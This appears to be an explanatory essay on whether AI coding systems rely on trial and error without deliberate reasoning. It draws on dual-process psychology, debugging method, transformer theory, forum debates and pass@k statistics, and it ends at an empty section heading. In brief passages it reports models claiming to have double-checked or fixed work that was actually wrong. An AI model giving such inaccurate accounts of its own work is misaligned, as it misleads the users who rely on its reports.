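# Is trial-and-error learning by AI systems limited without general System 2 reasoning?

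## What do trial and error, System 2 reasoning and debugging mean here?

Trial and error means solving a problem by making attempts, observing which ones work, and keeping those. AI systems that write software rely on it heavily. Developers train them on large numbers of scored attempts, and once in use, the systems can edit a program, run its tests and edit it again until the tests pass. Some critics conclude that these systems mostly work by trial and error and lack the slow, deliberate reasoning (psychologists' "System 2") that people can apply to unfamiliar kinds of problems. Software bugs offer a way to test this claim. If the critics are right, AI systems should do well on bugs where they can easily retry fixes against a reliable test, and badly on other bugs.

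Several of those words have more than one meaning, and the argument comes out differently depending on which meaning a reader has in mind.

### Models and agents

A large language model, or just "model", is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents and code, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, the software running it picks one, and the process repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce a different answer each time, which is why repeated attempts can be useful.

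A chain of thought is text that the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Given the problem 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408. The model uses everything written so far to compute what comes next, so it can use the intermediate results much as a person uses notes on scrap paper.

A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring attempts more likely in future. When a program does the scoring, for example by running tests on code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other models can write a chain of thought if a user asks for one, but reasoning models do it routinely and at much greater length.

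An agent is a model that acts in a loop: it runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. The program around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness"), gives it tools, instructions and any memory that carries over between steps. A typical coding agent can search and edit files and run tests. Something also has to determine whether an attempt worked. Software testers call this the oracle, and it may be a test suite, a reference program to compare output against, or a human reviewer.

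### Where the trial and error happens

In training, trial and error changes the model's weights. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of small bug-fixing tasks. It writes several patches (code changes meant to fix the bug) for each task, a program runs the tests, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make patches like the successful ones more likely. These changes remain after the attempts end, and their effect can carry over to other tasks. Researchers disagree about how much this process creates new abilities and how much it selects abilities the model already had.

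A model's weights don't change while it is in use. An agent that tries a patch, sees a test fail and tries another has learned only in the sense that the failed patch and the error message are now part of the text it is working from. It loses that information if the session ends or the scaffold trims the text to save space. In a cruder form of trial and error, which involves no learning, a user draws several separate answers and keeps one that passes. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

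People who say that models "just do trial and error" may mean how the models are trained or how they work when used. Trial and error in training could have taught a model to form and test hypotheses, or only given it a large stock of familiar fixes. The training history alone is not enough to tell which, so the argument has to be based on how the model handles an actual bug.

### System 1 and System 2

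The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the labels System 1 and System 2 in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the book, he describes System 1 as working automatically and quickly, with little or no effort, and System 2 as giving attention to mental work that demands it. System 1 reads a billboard or answers 2 + 2, while working out 17 × 24 requires System 2. A person has to go through the steps in order and hold partial results in memory, which takes enough attention that they should not try it while turning into heavy traffic. Practice can make a demanding skill automatic, which is why a chess master may see a strong move at once. Kahneman also warns that the labels describe mental activity without explaining it. When he writes "System 2 calculates products", he means that mental arithmetic takes voluntary effort.

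Kahneman borrowed the terms "System 1" and "System 2" from Keith Stanovich and Richard West, but Stanovich has since given them up. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, because "System 1" suggests a single system where the brain has many. Their definition is narrower than the popular one. Type 2 processing uses working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. It also involves "cognitive decoupling", the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from one's picture of the real one, which makes hypothetical thinking possible. Type 1 processing runs by itself once something triggers it. On this account, speed, consciousness and correctness are correlated with the type of processing but don't define it, and either type can produce a correct or a biased answer.

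Part of their evidence comes from experiments with short logical arguments. Participants accepted invalid arguments 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 10% of the time when it was not. Under time pressure, or with a second task occupying working memory, belief influences people's answers more and their logical accuracy falls. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions only made the task harder, people would guess more and their errors would look random. Instead, the errors tend to match people's beliefs, as expected if the slower process could not override an automatic response.

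Other psychologists deny that thinking divides in this way. Researchers sort mental processes by whether they are conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) restate their case, first made earlier that year, for abandoning this typology. They argue that nobody has shown that the four features go together, that there are good reasons to think they don't, and that the features themselves are incoherent. Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, had objected that a dual-process theory needs only one defining feature, so the others need not occur with it. Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a feature that correlates with nothing yields no predictions. They also quote the defenders' own papers, which still describe Type 1 as fast and Type 2 as slow.

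That last point is fair. The charge that the theory predicts nothing is weaker, at least against the 2013 paper, in which Evans and Stanovich predict that people of higher cognitive ability will do better on abstract problems, and that this advantage will fade when realistic content offers an easy route to the answer. But even De Neys, who signed the 2018 defence, has since criticised the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce responses that the other cannot (*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, 2022). If he is right, a correct answer to a hard logical problem does not show that anyone deliberated over it.

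We should be careful about inferring Type 2 thinking in AI from surface signs. A reasoning model that runs for ten minutes and writes pages of intermediate steps is slow, sequential and wordy, but none of these features defines Type 2 thinking, even in people. A logical-sounding explanation doesn't prove much either, because people who give a typical wrong answer on a reasoning test often justify it by appealing to logic.

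Riedmiller (2025), in the master's thesis *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, uses an analysis of computational complexity to support aligning neural networks with System 1 and symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit rules, with System 2. But if a neural network counts as System 1 because of how it is built, then nothing it does when debugging can be evidence for or against its using System 2 reasoning.

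### Deliberate general reasoning as a list of abilities

AI research has no settled definition to borrow. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, observe that the field lacks a clear, consistent definition or measure of reasoning ability, and that early tests often scored only the final answer and ignored how a model reached it. A more useful definition names things that an observer can check. "Deliberate general reasoning" will therefore mean the ability to:

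- state explicit hypotheses about what is going on;
- derive what each hypothesis predicts;
- choose a test whose result will differ depending on which hypothesis is true;
- record what the results have excluded, and stop returning to it;
- do all of this on unfamiliar material.

Nothing in the list requires consciousness or a human kind of memory, and a system may have some of the abilities without the others.

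Sometimes choosing a poor test of a hypothesis does not show that a model lacks deliberate reasoning, because people often choose poor tests too. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they would turn over to find out whether every card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only an A without a 3 could break the rule. Turning over the 3 cannot refute it. According to Evans and Stanovich, only around 10% of participants get this right, and most choose either the A alone or the A and the 3.

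"Unfamiliar" is the least precise word in the list. Samiei and colleagues propose one way to define it: a problem tests reasoning when even its simplest solution is more complex than any solution in the training data. A learner who has seen only short Roman numerals such as IV and XX must combine several rules to read LXXXIX. Length is a poor guide to complexity, because a short puzzle may take many more steps than a long string of identical letters. This definition captures depth of reasoning well, but a simple bug in an obscure programming language is also unfamiliar, for reasons that have little to do with depth. Both kinds of unfamiliarity are difficult to establish for commercial models, since developers seldom publish their training data.

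### Debugging

Debugging starts from a failure, which is observed wrong behaviour, and works back to a defect, which is the mistake in the code. It has five stages: the programmer reproduces the failure on demand, locates the defect, explains how the defect leads to the failure, patches the code, and checks that the patch removes the failure without causing new ones. In practice, programmers skip stages or return to earlier ones, and they can patch a program without explaining the failure.

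The root cause is the defect that explains the failure, and it may be some distance from where the failure appears. "Scientific Debugging", a chapter of computer scientist Andreas Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail*, gives the example of a program that should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. Zeller inspects the sorting routine's input and finds three numbers instead of two: 11, 14 and a stray 0. The routine sorts these correctly, and the defect is in the line that calls it, which passes a count that is one too high.

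Zeller's method adapts the scientific method. The programmer observes the failure, invents a hypothesis consistent with it, derives a prediction, and runs an experiment. They refine the hypothesis if the prediction holds and look for another if it fails. The process ends with a diagnosis, which consists of an explanation of the failure and a prediction that a particular change will remove it. Zeller recommends keeping a written logbook, and compares debugging without one to playing the code-breaking game Mastermind from memory. He does not think every bug needs the formal procedure. Experienced programmers often identify the cause immediately, and he suggests allowing ten minutes of "quick-and-dirty" work first.

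A short Python program, adapted from the same chapter, shows the difference between this and guessing. `sort` takes the first element off a list, sorts the rest, and uses `insert` to put the element back in its proper place.

```python
def insert(x, items):
    if not items:
        return [x]
    first, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    if x <= first:
        return items + [x]
    return [first] + insert(x, rest)

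def sort(items):
    return insert(items[0], sort(items[1:])) if items else []
```

Suppose the only test of a sorting program is that `sort([2, 1, 3])` should return `[1, 2, 3]`, but it returns `[3, 1, 2]`. Someone who guesses might suspect the comparison and change `<=` to `>=`. The output is still `[3, 1, 2]`, so they learn only that this edit did not help. They might then guess that the new element should go in front, and replace `items + [x]` with `[x, first]`. Now the test passes, and a loop that stops at the first passing test would stop here. But the program is still broken, because the patch discards everything after the first element of the list, so `sort([1, 2, 3])` returns `[1, 2]`.

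The systematic approach leaves the code alone at first and asks what each possible explanation implies.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `insert` works and the defect is in `sort` | `insert(1, [3])` returns `[1, 3]` | `[3, 1]` | rejected |
| The comparison in `insert` is the wrong way round | Larger elements go astray too, so `insert(5, [3])` does not return `[3, 5]` | `[3, 5]` | rejected |
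| The comparison is right, but smaller elements go to the end of the list | `insert(1, [3, 4])` returns `[3, 4, 1]` | `[3, 4, 1]` | confirmed |

The patch follows from the third row and changes `items + [x]` to `[x] + items`. The second row also rules out the `>=` idea, so nobody has to try it. The patch still needs to be checked. A debugging guide from UC San Diego's programming course *CSE 15L, Spring 2010* (2010) advises students to treat "the bug is fixed" as another hypothesis with its own predictions. Here that means testing the patch on a list already in order, a list with repeated numbers and an empty list, as well as the list that failed.

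The software engineer Edward Yang applies the same contrast to AI models in a short note also titled *Scientific Debugging*. He writes that a non-reasoning model will guess at a fix and try to get it right in one go. In an agent loop, it can rerun the tests and try random changes until something works, but he thinks it is more likely to end up in a "death loop". In his example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet expected the installation tool `pip` to be present in an environment that did not include it, could not work out what was wrong, and used a lot of text on unfocused attempts to fix it. He reports a general opinion among programmers that reasoning models are better for debugging. He also finds that a model will usually make the right change once a person has told it what is wrong, which suggests that the weakness is in diagnosis rather than patching. These are one programmer's observations, without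 measurements, and the models he names date from early 2025.

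## What exactly is the argument, and who disputes it?

No single author owns the argument. Its parts come from academic papers on planning, an essay on measuring intelligence and several posts on the forum LessWrong, and the people who wrote them disagree about how far it goes. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A language model gets its abilities from the examples in its training data and from attempts that earned a reward. In use, it proposes answers that resemble those, and something else keeps the ones that pass a check.
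2. This works only if checking is cheap and reliable, and if a correct answer is similar enough to familiar ones for the model to propose it within a reasonable number of tries.
3. Other problems require deliberate general reasoning.
4. Models lack deliberate general reasoning.

**Conclusion:** models will do well on bugs that they can retry cheaply against a reliable test, and badly on other bugs.

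Both sides expect models to do well on easily tested bugs, so good results there don't support the claim that models lack general reasoning. Failure on bugs that are harder to test is better evidence, but it can have causes other than poor reasoning. For example, an agent with no access to the server where a bug appears may fail however well it reasons.

The word "lack" can also mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

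| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| In principle | Models of the present kind cannot reason generally | A proof that they can carry out the necessary steps, or a model that plainly does it |
| Efficiency | They can, but they need so much data or computation that hard problems stay out of reach | Success on unfamiliar problems at a modest and falling cost |
| Reliability | Present models do it unreliably, and later ones may not have this weakness | Repeated failure even when every single step is easy for the model |

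### Can models reason in principle?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, comes closest to defending the in-principle version of the argument. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues compare a model to a giant System 1 and argue that models can neither plan nor check their own plans without help. Kambhampati has also pointed out that a model spends the same amount of computation on each piece of text it produces, whether the question is easy or hard, while planning problems can require long searches.

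Kambhampati's remedy is to keep the model and add outside checkers. The model proposes a plan, programs test it against an exact description of the problem, and any errors they find go into the next prompt. If the checkers are sound, any plan they accept is correct, but whether the system finds a plan depends on the quality of the model's proposals. A coding agent with a test suite works similarly, except that a test suite seldom covers everything a program should do. Kambhampati's view therefore implies that we should trust the agent's patches only as far as we trust the tests.

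His point about constant computation can be stated precisely in mathematics. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, so a longer problem gets more parallel work but no more sequential steps. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of fixed-depth circuits can. Most computer scientists believe that these circuits cannot solve some simple problems with many dependent steps, although nobody has proved it.

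Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a long list of swaps, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, saves time. A thousand swaps take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. The number of rounds still grows with the list, and if the standard conjecture is right, no fixed number of layers is enough for every list. Following a variable through a loop in a program can be the same kind of task.

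A chain of thought removes this limit. The model can write down the arrangement of the cups after the first swap, use that line to work out the second, and continue. Merrill and Sabharwal analysed this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). They asked what a transformer can compute if the number of steps it may write grows with the length *n* of its input:

- If the number of steps grows like log *n*, the transformer gains little over a single pass.
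- If it grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once. The cups are an example.
- If it grows like some power of *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time also grows no faster than some power of *n*.

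The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer outputs which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To retrieve the symbol in a particular cell, the transformer looks back through its own output for the last time the machine wrote there.

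Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem defeats the argument that a model can't do long sequential reasoning because it spends constant computation on each piece of text. The total computation still grows with the length of the chain of reasoning. The theorem doesn't show that any real model reasons well. It proves that suitable weights exist for an idealised transformer, but training may never find them. It also allows for very long chains, while real models have limited space and make mistakes.

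In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a prompt that got an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to correctly apply each of the 2,027 rules needed to imitate a universal computer. But they supplied the rules. A laptop is also a universal computer, and it can't debug anything until someone gives it a program for doing so. It remains an open question whether training gives models good procedures for unfamiliar problems, and whether models use them without being told to.

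### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC visual puzzles, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". This is roughly how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience, with more credit for tasks that differ from what it has met before. A chess program can beat every human and still score poorly on this measure, because it may have needed millions of games to learn one task. Showing that a model can do a task would therefore not satisfy Chollet, since developers can train a system to become skilled at almost any task if they have enough examples.

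The distinction matters for debugging because a correct patch looks the same however the agent arrived at it. One agent may have trained on a thousand similar bugs, while another figured out an unfamiliar program by reading its source code. Only the second has shown much intelligence in Chollet's sense. Chollet once expected large language models to stall on his puzzles, but in December 2024 he wrote that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had shown an ability, absent in earlier GPT models, to adapt to new tasks.

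Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, takes the efficiency argument further. He thinks models are good at a scattered set of problems whose solutions are in their training data, plus close variations on them. That would explain why a model can do one task but fail at another that would be just as easy for any person who could do the first. He predicts that reinforcement learning will make models reliable tools in certain fixed settings, but that the gains will not carry over significantly to domains where answers are hard to verify. He writes that coding agents fail once a codebase becomes complex enough, because they can't stay on course when the problem is far from the patterns they memorised.

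Ruthenis contrasts this with human reasoning in a passage quoted by Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong author. A person builds a new mental model of the problem and keeps correcting it until it fits, while a language model, he thinks, retrieves the most similar template and fills in the details. He compares the person's approach to colouring in a shape with a pencil, and the model's to covering it with ready-made paper cutouts. Enough cutouts can match any shape as closely as needed, but complicated shapes require an enormous number. Ruthenis therefore accepts that templates could match human reasoning in the limit, but expects that this would take far too many to be practical.

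This account is difficult to test. If a model solves a problem that looks new, Ruthenis can reply that something similar was in the training data, and outsiders usually can't check. But he does make predictions that could fail. He allowed that his other forecasts might be wrong if models "solved" mathematics, which he didn't expect.

Sotala's own evidence comes from tasks that should have been easy for the models of early 2025. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), he asked several models for the smallest number of moves needed to solve a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had double-checked its solution several times, but in that solution pieces disappeared from the board and made illegal moves. GPT-4.5 gave 30 as the minimum. The real minimum is 15, because the pieces have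 to travel 15 squares in total and Sotala found a solution of that length with an online solver.

Sotala then asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general before giving it this one. Claude named a suitable search method, and when it got the puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. The model had the knowledge it needed but didn't apply it without this hint. A commenter on the post reported that o3 had solved the same puzzle without the hint by writing a search program.

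In some of Sotala's examples, Claude 3.6 Sonnet repeatedly claimed to have found the bug in simple Python scripts it had written, each a few hundred lines or less, but its changes didn't fix it. Sotala says he found the bug himself once he spent ten minutes looking. He suggests that the model's template for dealing with broken code was to keep making random changes until something worked. On this view, trial and error is a habit that a model picks up from its training data and uses even when reading the code would be quicker.

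Sotala says that if later models pass all his tests, that won't be evidence that they can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), because developers could train them on those tasks. This is reasonable for tests he has published, but it means his examples can only support his argument. A fair test would need new problems that developers could not have trained on. Sotala is less committed to his conclusion than this suggests. He first gave a 70% probability to the claim that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, then cut it to "something like 30% at most" after a discussion with readers.

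### Missing ability or frequent mistakes?

A model can fail at a long problem even if it has every ability the problem requires. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers, have argued that many apparent failures of reasoning are failures of reliability. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 5% of steps, independently each time, its chance of getting through 15 steps is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. If the error rate falls to 1%, the chance rises to 86%. Someone who looked only at final answers might mistake the lower error rate for a new ability.

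This argument appears in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), by the pseudonymous LessWrong author eggsyntax. He defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that works in novel situations, and said he didn't know whether models could do it. He thought the answer would greatly affect when AGI arrives. If models can't reason generally, and neither larger models nor better scaffolds fix this, AGI will need at least one more breakthrough.

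The evidence that worried him most came from planning problems, scheduling and visual puzzles. Some of it had problems. To stop models from relying on memorised examples, researchers had disguised a block-stacking puzzle with invented vocabulary, in which one object could "feast" another. Eggsyntax noted that this was unnatural English, so the wording as well as the planning may have made the puzzle hard for the models.

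He later changed his mind. Looking back after 18 months, eggsyntax wrote that nearly all the evidence he had found most convincing had stopped applying to the best models within four months. In the introduction to his series of posts, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, he says he sees no fundamental architectural limit that would prevent language models from reaching AGI, by which he means doing most cognitive tasks as well as most people. If progress continues as expected, he is 80% confident that they will reach it. He also reports that in his own experiment, models worked out the rules of small, invented scientific domains, though not reliably and only up to some level of complexity. He had not published the results when he wrote this, so they should carry little weight for now.

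Sceptics and optimists explain the improvement in AI models differently. eggsyntax observes that when sceptics name a missing ability, the next generation of models usually has it. Sotala would answer that developers train for whatever the sceptics name. The size of the improvement can't show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether training on one kind of problem also removes failures on problems that nobody was targeting.

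Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, takes a middle position. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026), he argues that much of what models lack is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Remembering to check a sum when the answer matters is a metacognitive skill, whereas knowing how to add is a cognitive one. So are stopping in a long problem to ask what to do next and recalling what is still uncertain before changing the subject, which are both metacognitive. Herd thinks people overlook these skills because practice has made most of them automatic.

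His main evidence is a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared the reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. The people spent more time thinking about their strategy. The models often rechecked claims they had already verified, and on loosely structured problems they used a narrower range of strategies when they needed a wider one. In debugging, an agent with the first habit would test the same explanation again because it didn't take account of the earlier result.

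Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kinds of thinking that had helped most on each problem. This improved some results substantially but made others worse almost as often. So models can sometimes think in the right way but don't do so unprompted, and prompting them is an unreliable fix. Herd expects developers to narrow or close the gap soon with better training and scaffolds, though he admits that published studies offer little evidence about how soon. His strongest reason is that developers have a commercial incentive to work on it, because any given model would do more if it controlled its own thinking better. Herd also notes that the study by Kargupta and colleagues is the only one he knows of that directly compares people and reasoning models, and that it did not include the strongest commercial systems.

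### Is deliberation itself trial and error?

The most basic objection is to the contrast between trial-and-error learning and reasoning. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a 1960 paper on creative thought that every real gain in knowledge depends on "blind variation and selective retention". Something produces variations, a selection process picks out those that work, and a memory keeps them. By "blind" he meant that no one can know in advance which variation will succeed, since otherwise the knowledge being sought would already exist. The variations don't have to be random.

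People don't try things at random, but Campbell argued that the shortcuts they use, including their expertise, store the results of earlier trials. A programmer who looks first at the line that changed yesterday is using a rule that she or someone else learned from many earlier bugs. Defenders of language models can make the same argument, because training has given the models a great many such shortcuts.

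The philosopher Karl Popper gave a similar account of science, in which scientists propose conjectures, try to refute them, and keep the ones that survive, which then lead to new problems. He thought that an amoeba and Einstein both proceed by trial and error, but that the amoeba can die of its errors. Einstein put his theories into words and looked for their mistakes, and Popper said that this lets our hypotheses "die in our stead".

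In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged these ideas into a sequence of imaginary creatures:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes the ones whose behaviour works badly.
- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat those that bring a reward.
- Popperian creatures try out actions in an internal model of the world first, and discard the ones that turn out badly there.
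- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools for thinking that they get from their culture, such as words and numbers.

An agent that edits code, runs the tests and edits again is behaving like a Skinnerian creature. If it works out what an edit would do and rejects it without running anything, it is behaving like a Popperian one. A debugger and a written log of rejected hypotheses would be Gregorian tools. The same agent may work in all three ways on one bug, so we can't tell from its use of trial and error whether it deliberates.

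If Campbell and Popper are right that all learning is trial and error, the simplest form of the argument fails, because it treats trial and error as an inferior substitute for reasoning. But their account doesn't prove that models reason well either. The useful differences are in what an agent varies, where it tests the variations, and how much it learns when one fails. With the faulty sorting program, for example, the failed edit to the comparison ruled out only that edit, while rejecting the hypothesis behind it ruled out every patch of that kind.

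That gives the critics a better version of their claim, which is that models generate too many of the wrong trials and learn too little from each. It also makes the quality of an agent's internal model important. A programmer who misunderstands what a function does will reject good patches without running them, and so will an agent with the same misunderstanding. Running the code is often the better choice when it takes little time or compute.

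David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect trial and error to take AI beyond what it can learn from people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human-written data is running out as a source of progress in areas such as mathematics and coding. They think future agents should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions over long periods, and may find ways of reasoning that no human has used. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind theorem-proving system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

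Critics can reply that AlphaProof had nearly perfect feedback, because a program can check every step of a formal proof, and that they expect trial and error to succeed in such cases. Silver and Sutton answer that the world offers many other signals, such as exam results for an agent that helps someone learn a language, and that people can guide the choice of signal. But an exam result arrives late and has many causes, so the agent would learn much less from each attempt. Their proposal explains how trial and error might spread to new domains, but it doesn't show that it will be efficient there.

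A person can also accept the critics' distinction and still expect rapid progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) separates software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check from those that require many new ideas, and expects especially strong results on the first kind. Yet it also raises an earlier estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. The argument's practical importance depends partly on how much valuable work is easy to check.

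### What would change a sceptic's mind?

In July 2025, the AI theorist Cole Wyeth named a result that would change his mind, which most sceptics have not done. He was commenting on *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue in which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued against strong confidence that AGI would arrive within ten years, and Abram Demski took the other side. Wyeth thought that models' greatest weakness was agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal competently over many steps. He pointed to their poor performance at running a vending machine business and playing Pokémon. He wrote that he would accept the case for short timelines with at least 75% confidence if he saw competent agentic behaviour.

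Another commenter asked whether it would count if an AI often completed messy, week-long software tasks, including the debugging. Wyeth said yes, and that even a lower bar would change his mind, namely time horizons on "realistic SWE tasks" passing 8 to 16 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

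Models have arguably reached this mark. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, although *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) cautions against taking the number literally, because there are few very long tasks and their human completion times are often guesses. It is harder to say whether the tasks were "realistic". Ruthenis had already objected that METR, the research organisation that produces these estimates, used unusually clean environments with little room for error. METR (2026) itself reports that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between domains and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

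After the Opus 4.6 result, Wyeth conceded a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and wrote that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though he said this one measure was not his main reason. In an earlier comment, he had acknowledged that he underestimated how far reasoning models could improve. At that point he still considered long sequences of decisions their greatest weakness and said agents were not very useful outside coding. He left open whether that reflected a lasting limit or only what developers had chosen to train for so far.

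## How far can trial and error go in principle, and what would that mean for debugging?

How far trial and error can go in fixing a bug depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed, how long each attempt takes, how much a failure rules out, and whether a patch that passes the tests is correct. Any one of these can multiply the work by ten or more.

### Repeated attempts at one bug

Suppose a model writes a correct patch for some bug with probability *p*, and a reliable test recognises a correct patch. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so earlier failures don't change the chance of the next one. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

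pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.02 of success, the model needs 1/*p* = 50 attempts on average. The chance of success within 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A 90% chance requires 114 attempts, since 0.98¹¹⁴ is about 0.1.

At 10 seconds an attempt, 50 attempts take about 8 minutes and 114 take 19 minutes. If each attempt takes 6 hours, perhaps because the failure only appears late in a long simulation, 50 attempts take 12.5 days and 114 take more than four weeks. The model is equally good at writing patches in both cases. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower their total cost.

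Better guesses can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the average number of attempts needed falls from 50 to 5, and the number needed for a 90% chance of success falls from 114 to 11. But if the model would never write the correct patch, *p* is zero and no number of attempts will help.

The formula fits a user who draws many separate answers, but it fits an agent less well because the agent sees its earlier failures. The agent may do better than the formula predicts if it learns from them, or worse if it keeps returning to the same bad idea.

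Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeed, the obvious method is to put *c*/*n* into the formula as *p*, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this underestimates pass@k on average. The paper instead uses the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* include a success. With one success in ten attempts, five picked at random include it half the time, so the paper's method estimates pass@5 at 50%, compared with 41% from the obvious method.

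### Why a mixed set of problems improves slowly

Because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, a model's average success rate can overstate how much repeated attempts help. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The model's actual success rates give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra attempts add little on problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

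Repeated attempts can still produce large gains. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, using the projects' own tests to check each solution. One model solved 15.9% of the issues in a single attempt and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt.

Brown and colleagues found that success often followed a power law in the number of attempts, meaning that each doubling of the attempts divided the remaining failures by the same factor. This is surprising because, on a single problem, the chance of failing every attempt should fall exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, every additional attempt halves the chance of having failed so far.

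Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. If a set of problems has success rates *p* spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all values of *p*, which is 1/(*k* + 1). So 10% remain after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. The chance that any given problem is still unsolved falls exponentially with more attempts, but the problems left over are increasingly those with a tiny *p*.

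In general, how fast the unsolved share shrinks depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero. If the density of success rates *p* near zero is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹, for some positive number *b*, then the unsolved share after *k* attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the success rates have this pattern. A small *b* means many very hard problems. If *b* is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. If hardly any problems have success rates close to zero, the unsolved share falls faster than any power law, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also proves.

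Nobody can safely extend such a curve far beyond the number of attempts made. After 10 attempts, a problem with a success rate of 0.001 will usually show 10 failures, just like a problem the model can never solve. After 5,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly have solved the first problem but not the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that *n* attempts at each problem do not determine pass@k for any *k* above *n*, however many problems the benchmark contains. At large *k*, the result depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, so *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using most of the attempts on those.

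Some problems stay unsolved even after many attempts. Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per problem from each of the Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, and no model solved any problem in a set from programming contests. Stronger systems also fail on some problems. According to Iyengar, all 175 submitted systems failed to solve the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports repeated attempts at 1,087 bug-fixing tasks after an audit of their descriptions and tests. All attempts succeeded on 379 tasks, some succeeded on 570, and none succeeded on 138. More sampling is most useful for the 570 and may not help with the 138.

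### What reasoning adds

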